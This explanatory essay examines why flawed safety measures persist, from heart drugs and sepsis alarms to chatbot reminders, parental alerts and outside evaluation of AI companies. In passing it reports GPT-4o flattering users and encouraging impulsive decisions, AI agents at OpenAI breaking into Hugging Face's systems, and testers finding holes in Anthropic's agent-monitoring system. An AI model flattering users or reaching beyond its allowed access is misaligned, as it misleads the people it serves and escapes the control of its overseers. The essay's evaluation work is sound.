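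Daniel Niven and colleagues (2015) studied the records of more than 350,000 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. The share of patients under tight blood sugar control rose slowly and steadily after the small, favourable Leuven trial, but did not fall after the large, unfavourable NICE-SUGAR trial. The records show patients' blood sugar but not their doctors' targets, so some doctors may have relaxed their targets without much effect on the readings. Even so, doctors responded far more clearly to the Leuven trial than to NICE-SUGAR.

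Researchers also go on citing claims that large trials have contradicted. Athina Tatsioni and colleagues (2007) followed three of them: that vitamin E prevents heart disease, that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that oestrogen prevents dementia. In 2005, five years after the main contrary trial, half of the articles that cited the original vitamin E studies still did so favourably. For the other two claims, the figure in 2006 was about 62%. Some of the articles were by specialists in other fields who may never have come across the trials. Others defended the claims, arguing for example that the trials had used the wrong dose or the wrong patients. Such objections are hard to dismiss because they are occasionally correct.

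### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic sells patient-record software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so an early warning should too, and hundreds of hospitals turned the model on.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, three years after the model's release. The alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. These figures imply that only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The alarm caught sepsis that a clinician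 had missed in just 7% of the sepsis patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

The dispute with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to matter to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alarm could look accurate in the records without giving the doctor any new information.

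Results elsewhere varied widely, as measured by the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Michigan's figure was 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests. A hospital that had not run its own test could not know whether its alarm was fairly good or worse than guessing.

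Epic responded in 2022 by releasing a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

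The study was not designed to measure deaths, so it could not show whether the alarm saves lives. It came out more than three years after the second version, so the update went without a large outside test for about as long as the original had.

Almost four years after the Michigan study, many hospitals had not moved to the better version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. Some of the 125 may have tested the old version locally and found it adequate, and retraining the new one takes staff and data. But hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, so many probably didn't know whether the old version was adequate.

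Dutta and colleagues also describe a more careful introduction. Their hospital group, Mass General Brigham, ran the second version in the background for almost six months in 2024 before considering using it. It scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians could not see the scores.

### The outside test of Instagram's teen safety tools

Meta introduced Instagram's Teen Accounts in September 2024, with private profiles, limits on messages and reminders to leave the app. It grouped them with safety tools it had announced over the previous decade. A year later, the US campaign group Fairplay produced *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) with other child-safety groups, academics from Cybersecurity for Democracy, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive.

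The testers could test 47 of the 53 safety announcements on Meta's public list. They set up accounts for teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned strangers, and checked each tool in March 2025 or in June and July. They rated a tool red if it no longer existed or a user could get around it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described. Thirty tools were red, nine yellow and eight green.

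A filter for abusive messages failed to react even to phrases Meta had used to promote it in a press release, according to Jeff Horwitz of Reuters. In March, an adult could message a teenager who did not follow him, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta seemed to have fixed this by the summer. Parental approval for changes to settings and a mode that silences notifications at night both worked.

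Meta's spokesman called the report misleading and said it misstated how the tools work. According to Horwitz, the spokesman added that teenagers in the new accounts had come across less sensitive material, had fewer unwanted approaches and used the app less at night. These claims about outcomes could be true even if every rating in the report is correct. The testers checked what the tools do and did not try to measure how often teenagers come to harm, as Fairplay acknowledges. A tool that a determined 15-year-old can evade in three minutes may still protect one who isn't trying to evade it. But Meta gave no figures with its claims that an outsider could check. According to First Amendment Watch, it also has not disclosed what share of parents use its controls.

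The headline number needs some care because nine of the 30 red tools could not be triggered at all and had apparently been dropped, which is a different failing from running but not working. The groups involved also campaign for stricter laws, and parents who blame social media for their children's deaths founded two of them. But Reuters found independent support for part of the report. Its reporters got past a block on the search term "skinny thighs" by leaving out the space. They also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had not maintained its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content.

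Other platforms, like Instagram, have released tools to the public before any outsider tested them. In *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 70 ways of helping young people control their phone and social media use. They classed 18 as widely adopted but unevaluated, including time limits and blocking tools built into apps and platforms. Another 17 had good evidence but reached few people, mostly because they needed trained staff. The review relied on the first 100 Google Scholar results for each type of setting, so it may have missed some evaluations.

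### Which features made errors last

Some of these errors lasted much longer than others. The CAST investigators stopped giving patients two drugs within two years of enrolling the first patient, while prisons were still running Scared Straight visits four decades after the first trial with bad results. A few well-known cases can't prove what caused the difference.

In nearly all of the cases, the people using the measure saw only its apparent successes. A doctor saw a steadier heart tracing and a prison officer saw a frightened boy, but neither saw the comparison group. This explains how the errors could start and why experience did not correct them. It doesn't explain why some persisted after trials exposed them, since the heart drugs had also appeared to work and doctors abandoned them fairly quickly.

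The kind of bad result seems to affect whether people abandon a measure. CAST found extra deaths, which are hard to dispute. DARE's evaluators found no effect, which a school that liked its police officer could easily dismiss. Doctors kept tightly controlling blood sugar after a trial found harm, but the difference was under three percentage points, among patients who were already very ill.

The cases also differ in who could end the practice. A single manufacturer could withdraw encainide for the whole country. Many prisons and police forces each had to decide to end Scared Straight, and each hospital had to decide to replace the old sepsis alarm. Meta could repair its message block for every teenager at once, as an AI company could with a chatbot. Central control makes a quick correction possible but does not guarantee one. Meta also left discontinued tools on its public list of protections,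 where parents could still count them as safeguards.

Measures that didn't work also stayed in use where dropping them looked like neglect. A hospital that turns off a sepsis alarm still has to watch for sepsis, and it may expect blame for the next case it misses. A head teacher who cancels DARE has to tell parents what the school will do about drugs instead. DARE dropped its old lessons when it had new ones to replace them, and the hospitals that replaced Epic's first alarm with its second never had to go without one.

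## Do mistaken safety measures last in AI products?

A lasting error is a safety measure that stays in use, or that people still trust, after public evidence that it fails. Scared Straight became one when prisons kept running the visits for decades after the first trials had poor results. A fault that a company finds and repairs doesn't count, however serious. In 2025, TechCrunch got ChatGPT to produce sexual content on teenagers' accounts, and OpenAI called this a bug and said it was working on a fix. If the fix came soon and worked, the bug was not a lasting error.

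How long an error lasts should be counted from the day the bad result becomes public. ChatGPT's age prediction had been running for 260 days when Common Sense Media published a test in which it never moved an account to the teen mode. That was a long wait, but the result came out only on 7 October 2026, so it is too early to call the failure a lasting error. There is no agreed deadline after which a slow repair becomes a lasting error, and a sensible one would depend on the fault. A company can correct a wrong hotline number in an afternoon but may need months to improve how its software detects a crisis.

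Public evidence also covers only failures that somebody has looked for. A parental alert that arrives on time but does no good would pass every output test, so it could stay in use for years without meeting the definition.

### How quickly a company can undo a mistake

Errors in AI products ought to be short-lived, because the company runs the software centrally and can change it for every user within days. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

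- On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend staff watched how people were using the model and read their feedback. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

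The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI attributes the withdrawal to early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and no outcome study prompted it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was praising almost any idea, including delusions.

Mistaken safety measures may be harder to undo than the GPT-4o update was. That update changed the model's personality and was not a safety measure, so restoring the old version removed no protection. Users could also see the flattery in the model's replies. A parent who gets no alert can't tell whether her daughter is fine or the alert has failed, so she wouldn't know to complain.

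Quick repairs make little difference if a fault takes a long time to notice. If nobody notices a faulty alert for a year and the company then takes a month to repair it, families have the fault for 395 days. Repairing it in one day would cut that to 366 days, only 7% less.

Before the launch, OpenAI also ran a small trial with a comparison group, and users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It now thinks that one cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The trial also used such ratings to judge the new version, so it was poorly suited to detecting the fault. A company that judged safety measures in the same way could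 keep a popular but useless one in use for a long time.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics looked good.

### Copying, false confidence and universal release

If one company copies another's crisis message, it also copies any flaw in it, and a later fix by the first company won't correct the copy. There is little evidence that this happens. *Companion chatbots* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had systems to detect talk of self-harm and direct users to crisis resources. The companies may have arrived at this measure separately, since a hotline number is an obvious thing to offer and clinicians probably give every company similar advice.

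A mistaken safety measure could also last because parents rely on it and drop other precautions. Common Sense Media worries that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents "false confidence", but it tested the product and did not study what parents do. The concern is still reasonable, even for measures that partly work. In a hypothetical example, parents who regularly look through their teenagers' chats notice 30% of crises, and an alert catches 25%. If the two work independently and parents keep looking, they learn of about 48% of crises (1 − 0.70 × 0.75). If they stop looking because they have the alert, they learn of 25%, down from 30% before the alert existed.

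Regulators might relax in a similar way by treating a weak rule as a reason to do without a stronger one. A possible case is from 2025, when California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept such chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. The veto is poor evidence that the weaker law displaced the stronger bill, because in the part of his veto message quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors and did not mention SB 243.

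The third mechanism, universal release, is supported mostly by logic. Once a measure applies to every teenager, there is no comparison group, and experience alone is unlikely to show that the measure is useless. Withholding the measure from some teenagers would restore the comparison, but a law that requires it for everyone may not allow that.

### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars companies from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express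 suicidal thoughts. These requirements apply to users of all ages.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

The law provides few ways to learn whether any of this helps. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The law limits the reports to the items it lists, so they can't show whether anyone contacted a crisis service or was safer afterwards. An earlier version of the bill required regular audits by independent third parties, with a public summary. Trade groups including TechNet objected that auditing general-purpose chatbots would add significant costs without reducing risk much. The California Assembly Committee on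 Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that audits would stop companies "grading their own homework", but the legislature left the audit requirement out of the final law.

A company that found the reminders harmful could not legally drop them while the rule was in force. It could soften the wording, but it would still have to deliver both messages on schedule. People injured by a breach of the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

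*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026), a review of 27 studies on mental health chatbots, lists SB 243 among the "actionable models for governance", although the law had not yet produced any results. The review came out in May 2026, four months after the law took effect, and its literature search had ended in January.

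### The dispute over the reminders

Supporters of the reminders argue that young people form strong bonds with companion chatbots and may withdraw from other people. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the committee that frequent notices were a reasonable way to protect young users. Regular reminders are also easy to add, and they might interrupt a long session when a teenager would be willing to stop.

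TechNet and its allies argued that the reminders were unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots because people are much less likely to mistake ChatGPT for a person than to mistake a realistic companion character for one. The committee replied that deception was not the main concern, because people can form intense and harmful attachments to a chatbot they know is artificial. It cited a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT.

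The committee's reply is a good reason to include ChatGPT in the law, but it weakens the case for this remedy. If the danger is attachment among people who already know that the chatbot is software, reminding them gives them no new information. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo make a similar point in their opinion paper. In UW-Milwaukee's account, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to.

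Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could distress isolated users, but they may do less harm during less emotional conversations, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One death can't show that reminders cause such wishes, but it does suggest that knowing a chatbot isn't human may fail to protect someone, and that the timing of a reminder could matter.

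Neither side can cite a trial of the reminder that California requires. The legislative analysis cites no study of whether reminders work, and the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found no detectable effect from a plain reminder, involved only adults in a single short conversation. California's reminder also combines a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the chatbot is not human. The suggestion might help even if the statement does nothing, and a study of the combined notice could not separate their effects.

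Many young users may never see the three-hour reminder. The committee's analysis cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the service, which would be too little to trigger it. The law also doesn't say whether opening a new chat restarts the three-hour count, as it seems to in ChatGPT.

### How long the rule will last

A law can keep a mistaken measure in place for decades, but California is already replacing this one. In January 2026 Senator Stephen Padilla, who wrote SB 243, was promoting a bill to tighten its rules on sexual content. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, industry groups complained that legislators were amending the law before anyone could "observe how the original law operates in practice". On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed another Padilla bill, SB 1119, which makes much broader changes. OpenAI publicly supported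 it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

SB 1119 deletes the three-hour reminder and SB 243's other special duties towards known minors. Instead, companies must give children "usage reminders" and periodic notices that they are talking to an AI, with no fixed interval. Children will also have a default limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

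The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). For the six months in between, California would seem to have no rule requiring regular reminders for minors, although companies would still have to identify a chatbot that a reasonable person might take for a human. If a company switched its reminders off in January and on again in July, researchers could check whether its users' behaviour or distress changed each time.

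The three-hour rule will therefore have been in force for only a year, so it can hardly become a lasting error like DARE. But evidence about its effects doesn't seem to have driven the change. The legislature dropped the interval before the first annual reports were due and kept the idea behind it. If telling lonely teenagers that their companion isn't real harms them, the new notices could do the same harm at different times. The new law's independent audits check whether companies comply, so a company that delivered a harmful notice exactly as required would pass that part of the audit.

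### The same chatbots, tested again

Repeated tests can show whether companies fix the problems that outsiders report. Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT three times since the autumn of 2025.

| Date of rating | What it covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ChatGPT | High Risk |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT's support for teenagers' mental health | Unacceptable Risk |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT with its teen mode, including mental health support | Unacceptable Risk |

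The ratings in the table do not show that ChatGPT got worse, because they don't cover the same thing. The 2026 assessment merged two earlier testing plans and added longer crisis conversations and tests for severe harms. A product could improve and still get a lower rating on this harder test. Common Sense Media warns that its 2025 and 2026 results do not directly measure how the product changed.

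Common Sense Media (2025) found that by November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm, but still missed signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. The companies had apparently worked on the danger that was getting the most public attention. A year later, ChatGPT was still failing to make some warranted referrals for psychosis and mania.

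Campbell and colleagues found that chatbots' responses about suicide improved over time, but that critical gaps remained at higher levels of risk, according to a one-sentence summary by Shankar and colleagues. The summary gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how large the improvement was. If the pattern is general, an average score could rise while the users in most danger benefit little.

A change that answers one criticism can create a new problem. In 2025 Common Sense Media objected that ChatGPT kept conversations going by ending its replies with questions. In the summer of 2026, 28% of ChatGPT's replies to the prompts that warranted a crisis resource still ended with a question, compared with 2% after the teen mode launched. But many of the lost questions had been safety checks, and the testers now criticised their absence. ChatGPT also kept inviting teenagers to continue the conversation,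 with offers of help instead of questions. A tester who counted only the questions would have recorded a success. OpenAI may have made the change for reasons other than this criticism, such as a wish for shorter replies.

### The alerts that arrived late

Outsiders have followed ChatGPT's parental alerts more closely than any other safety measure, from launch through a bad result to a possible repair. OpenAI launched the alerts on 29 September 2025. On 23 October, Common Sense Media reported that they often arrived more than 24 hours late, which it said would be too late in a real crisis.

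In its next round of tests, between 13 July and 17 August 2026, one alert took three hours and another three days. The delays had therefore been public for at least 263 days when an alert again arrived days late. If that counts as the same fault, it is a lasting error by any reasonable deadline. After the teen mode launched in August, two alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the topic, so OpenAI may have fixed the delay. The disputed failure to send any alerts to new accounts is a separate problem.

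The evidence for both the error and the repair is weak, because each round in 2026 produced only two alerts. Common Sense Media did not say how many alerts it received in 2025. Delays of three hours and three days in the same round could mean the system was generally slow, or that it was reacting to messages other than the ones the testers had in mind.

The delays were public knowledge when California wrote parental alerts into law. Under SB 1119, a company that detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things: alert a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. It must send the alert "as soon as practicable", but the law sets no limit in minutes or hours. Companies can choose between the two measures, so they have some room to abandon alerts if alerts prove useless,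 and the exception for dangerous homes addresses one way an alert could backfire. The company must also tell the child about the alert, which is fairer to the child but might push some teenagers towards a product that sends none.

One measure in one product can't show how long mistaken measures usually last. Common Sense Media did not design its three assessments to follow faults until OpenAI fixed them, and the review by Shankar and colleagues doesn't follow individual measures either. An estimate would need a list of measures chosen before anyone knew how they would perform, with the dates of each launch, bad result and repair. A list of famous cases would give the wrong answer because a faulty measure that nobody complains about leaves much less of a record. The GPT-4o withdrawal, for example, is well documented because users noticed the fault and OpenAI published an account of it.

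## What would bring testing closer to release?

California required chatbot reminders in SB 243 before anyone had published a trial of them. Researchers disagree about whether a trial should have come first.

### Acting first or testing first

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that science is now too slow to keep up with the products it studies. Amy Orben is a psychologist at Cambridge, and Nathan Matias leads a lab at Cornell that studies the effects of technology on people. An article from the University of Cambridge sets out the cycle they describe:

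1. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to outside scientists, who lack money and data.
2. The scientists can't produce good evidence of cause and effect in time.
3. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate.
4. The companies face little pressure, so they have even less reason to pay for research.

*Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), which the UK government commissioned, gives an idea of the delays. Researchers can spend over a year getting funding, and a study may take four years or more in total. (The study often cites Orben and Matias, so it isn't separate support for their argument.)

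Orben and Matias want researchers to test remedies while they are still gathering evidence of harm. Under their system of "minimum viable evidence", panels would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing. The panels could consist of affected communities, members of the public or experts who make rapid assessments. If a company obstructs outside research and keeps its own safety tests secret, the panel would ask for less evidence.

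Suppose 30 families report that a chatbot helped their teenagers hide an eating disorder. Researchers would normally try to establish that the chatbot makes eating disorders worse before testing a warning or a referral. Under the proposal, they could test the referral straight away, and the trial might also help show what was causing the harm.

One obvious objection to low thresholds is that they let in useless or harmful measures. Doctors gave heart patients flecainide because the danger was real and the remedy was plausible, but the drug killed people. Li and colleagues mention a similarly surprising 2018 study, which found that showing people opposing political views on social media can make them more polarised. The *Feasibility Study* also warns that societies have often blamed new technologies for harming children without good evidence, and that the resulting policies can fail or restrict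 children's freedom. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues for sounder methods before anyone draws conclusions about digital harm to young people.

A company's secrecy is also poor evidence of whether a particular remedy works. If a panel lowers its threshold because a company has withheld data, and the remedy then backfires, users suffer for the company's behaviour. Orben and Matias partly answer this objection by noting that the lower threshold only governs when testing can start. It gives nobody a reason to keep a remedy that fails. But a legislature under pressure may well skip the test and go straight to a mandate.

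### When a measure can be released and tested together

Li and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies can test reversible safeguards while evidence is still developing, but need stronger evidence of likely harm before adopting more restrictive measures.

How good this compromise is depends on how quickly a company would drop a measure that failed. Suppose a measure would prevent *b* crises a month if it works and cause *h* crises a month if it backfires, and *p* is the chance that it works. A test takes *T* months, and the company needs another *D* months to withdraw the measure after a bad result. Releasing the measure during the test beats waiting for the result if:

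*p* × *b* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × (*T* + *D*)

The left side is the harm that waiting would fail to prevent, and the right side is the harm that early release might cause. Suppose the possible benefit and harm are equally large (*b* = *h*) and the test takes six months. If the company withdraws a failed measure within a month, early release makes sense when the measure is at least 54% likely to work. If people keep using it for four years after the bad result, it must be at least 90% likely to work.

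The formula leaves out measures that do nothing and assumes that a pre-release trial with volunteers would be as informative as one with real users. But it shows why reversibility matters so much, and why a record of slow de-adoption is a reason for caution.

Acting early is also easier to defend when the measure is unlikely to do harm. In 2019 the World Health Organization recommended less screen time for children under five although the evidence was weak, partly because it found no sign that reducing sedentary screen time harms them. There is similarly little reason to wait before including a working hotline number in a crisis message.

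The case for requiring proof before release is strongest for measures whose effects can't be undone. A company can switch off parental alerts in a day, but it can't recall one that a violent father has already read, or recover passport scans that leaked from an age check. Suddenly cutting off people who depend on an AI companion carries a similar risk, because it may distress them within hours. The case is also strong when a measure would replace a safeguard that already works, or when a law would impose it on everyone, because the law may take years to repeal.

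However, if a company must prove that a safety measure works before releasing it, but can release the chatbot itself without proof, the cheapest choice is to release the chatbot with no safety measure. Such a rule therefore makes more sense when it covers the whole product. For example, it might require evidence that a companion app is safe for 14-year-olds before any of them can use it.

### A public register of measures

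A public register of safety measures would let researchers count the untested ones. A useful entry would contain:

- the launch date in each region;
- who gets the measure, and under what conditions;
- what the company claims it does, in words that a test could contradict;
- which harm it should reduce, and how the company will find out whether it does;
- the date of every major change, and of withdrawal.

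With such an entry, testers would have known in advance that ChatGPT's parental alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Meta would also have found it harder to leave discontinued tools on its list of protections.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that stating aims in advance changes what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome publicly, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those decades, and the easiest improvements may already have been made, but researchers who have named their outcome in advance can't switch unnoticed to a more favorable one.

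A register would take some staff time at companies and would be hard to keep complete, since many improvements have no launch date of their own. Companies would also object that details help people evade filters. They could address most of that concern by registering what a filter is for but not how it works.

*Bad If True*, from the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, proposes a list of possible harms instead of measures, an idea it takes from Orben and Matias. Members of the public would report bad experiences, and the list would record severe incidents before anyone had confirmed the cause. Each suspected harm would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Scientists could cite the list when applying for funding, and designers could start on a fix early.

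The public list would help most with harms that affect few people, which surveys and laboratory tests tend to miss because a chatbot behaves differently with each user. But a company could spend months on it for harm its product did not cause. Reports would also come disproportionately from people who are confident, angry or already suspicious of technology, so the number of reports would be a poor guide to the size of a problem. Orben and Matias suggest adding details of any role digital technology played to existing records, such as death registers. These records cover everyone but depend on an official asking the right question.

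### Trials that start on launch day

Under a policy of planned holdouts, a company would announce before launch how large the holdout will be, which outcomes count and when it will end.

The *Feasibility Study* describes proposals that would go further by requiring companies above a certain size to include measures of mental health and safety in their A/B tests and publish the findings. Most digital companies already run these tests, randomly giving users different versions of a product to see which one makes more money, so the random assignment would cost them almost nothing extra.

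Measuring harm would cost more. Usage records show whether a teenager came back the next day but not whether she felt better, so a company would have to survey users or obtain outside records, with consent. It would also take a legal risk, because anyone suing it could use a published result showing that a feature harmed children. The *Feasibility Study* cites reports that technology companies do little research on children because they fear a similar risk, attracting regulators. A mandate could overcome that reluctance, but companies would still have reason to choose the outcomes that are easiest to improve.

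Even a good trial can be out of date when it ends. In Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger writes that he has lost some of his faith in one-off field experiments on online behaviour. An adaptable trial would treat the AI model as a replaceable part:

1. The researchers fix the measure, the outcome and the comparison in advance, and get ethical approval for changes of model.
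2. They randomly assign each new participant to use the chatbot with or without the measure.
3. When the developer releases a new model, new participants use that one.
4. The researchers compare only people who used the same model, and then combine the results.

Doctors used a similar design to replace treatments during Britain's RECOVERY trial. They enrolled the first Covid-19 patient in March 2020, reported in June that a cheap steroid saved lives, and went on testing other drugs under the same protocol.

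An adaptable trial gives less certainty about each model. Suppose a trial enrols 8,000 people over a year in which the developer releases four models, with 2,000 people using each. If the combined result has a margin of error of one percentage point, the result for a single model has a margin of two points. The margin for the difference between the last model and the first three combined is about 2.3 points. The researchers could tell whether the measure helped over the year, but they might miss a modest decline after the last update. They would also need the developer to tell them about every change, since an unannounced update would mix results from two models.

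### Protection and a place to report

Outside testers often take a legal risk, and they may not know where to send what they find. In April 2025, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) compared them with people who look for security holes in ordinary software. Security researchers have "safe harbours", which are companies' promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. They also have reporting platforms and rewards, and Google alone had paid out $12 million in the previous year. For most AI flaws outside security, testers had none of these, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started to offer some rewards. Many testers therefore told nobody, emailed a single company or posted the flaw on social media.

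A safe harbour is easy to write but hard to limit, because a company can't tell whether someone who spends a week trying to get bomb-making instructions from its chatbot is a researcher or a terrorist. A safe harbour for testing parental alerts would be much less risky, since a tester using two accounts of her own endangers nobody.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a system for reporting AI flaws. They first compared 12 existing systems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields, and several systems accepted only security vulnerabilities. The team also consulted 49 experts. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on, such as the model version and whether the person was using the website or an app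 built by another company.

FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups. The reporter answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the form then shows only the relevant fields. It has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The reporter can then download the report and keep it private, or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Sending it to several at once would help if, for example, one trick defeated the filters of five chatbots, because the finder currently has to notify each company separately.

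FLARE-AI defines a flaw broadly enough to include a safety measure that breaks the company's own policy, so a missing parental alert should qualify. But reports, like complaints, can't show how often alerts fail. Each recipient would also have to pay staff to sort real flaws from mistakes and duplicates, and a reporting form doesn't oblige a company to fix anything. Reports about child abuse images are harder to handle because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. FLARE-AI includes guidance on this, which only one of the 12 existing systems gave.

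### Access to what companies know

Ian Russell had the phone of his daughter Molly, who died at 14, but he still spent years trying to get technology companies' data about her last months. Consumer Reports uses his case to show how hard it is for anyone outside a company to investigate a harm.

Researchers without company data mostly ask people how they use a product, and people remember this poorly. One review in the *Feasibility Study* covered 126 studies of social media and risky behaviour by teenagers. Only five of the 235 measures of social media use in those studies used recorded data in the way the reviewers had hoped. Users in some countries can legally request their own data and donate it to researchers, but the *Feasibility Study* reports that the quality varies. Companies can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily, which has disrupted many research projects.

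Even a small amount of data would make safety measures much easier to evaluate. Monthly totals would be enough to settle much of the argument about ChatGPT's parental alerts, without anyone outside OpenAI having to read a teenager's messages. Outcome evaluations would need more data, including records of individual users, which would create a real risk to privacy.

Wider access to the models themselves also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could leak trade secrets, and that someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out parts of its design. They suggest safeguards that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, rooms where evaluators read documents on site, and a single employee who handles all contact with the evaluators.

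### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and has much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Because the evaluator is there before launch, testing could start while a safety measure is still in development.

The idea gained support after AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model before release could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating AI companies, so it would benefit from the change it recommends.

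Two short trials of the approach had taken place by then. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

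In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four evaluators:

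- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR is doing two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is analysing them during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

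In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but said the arrangement gives them less access than Altman had promised. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that Apollo's agreement at least allows it to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then tell whether the evaluators found no problems or were unable to look for them.

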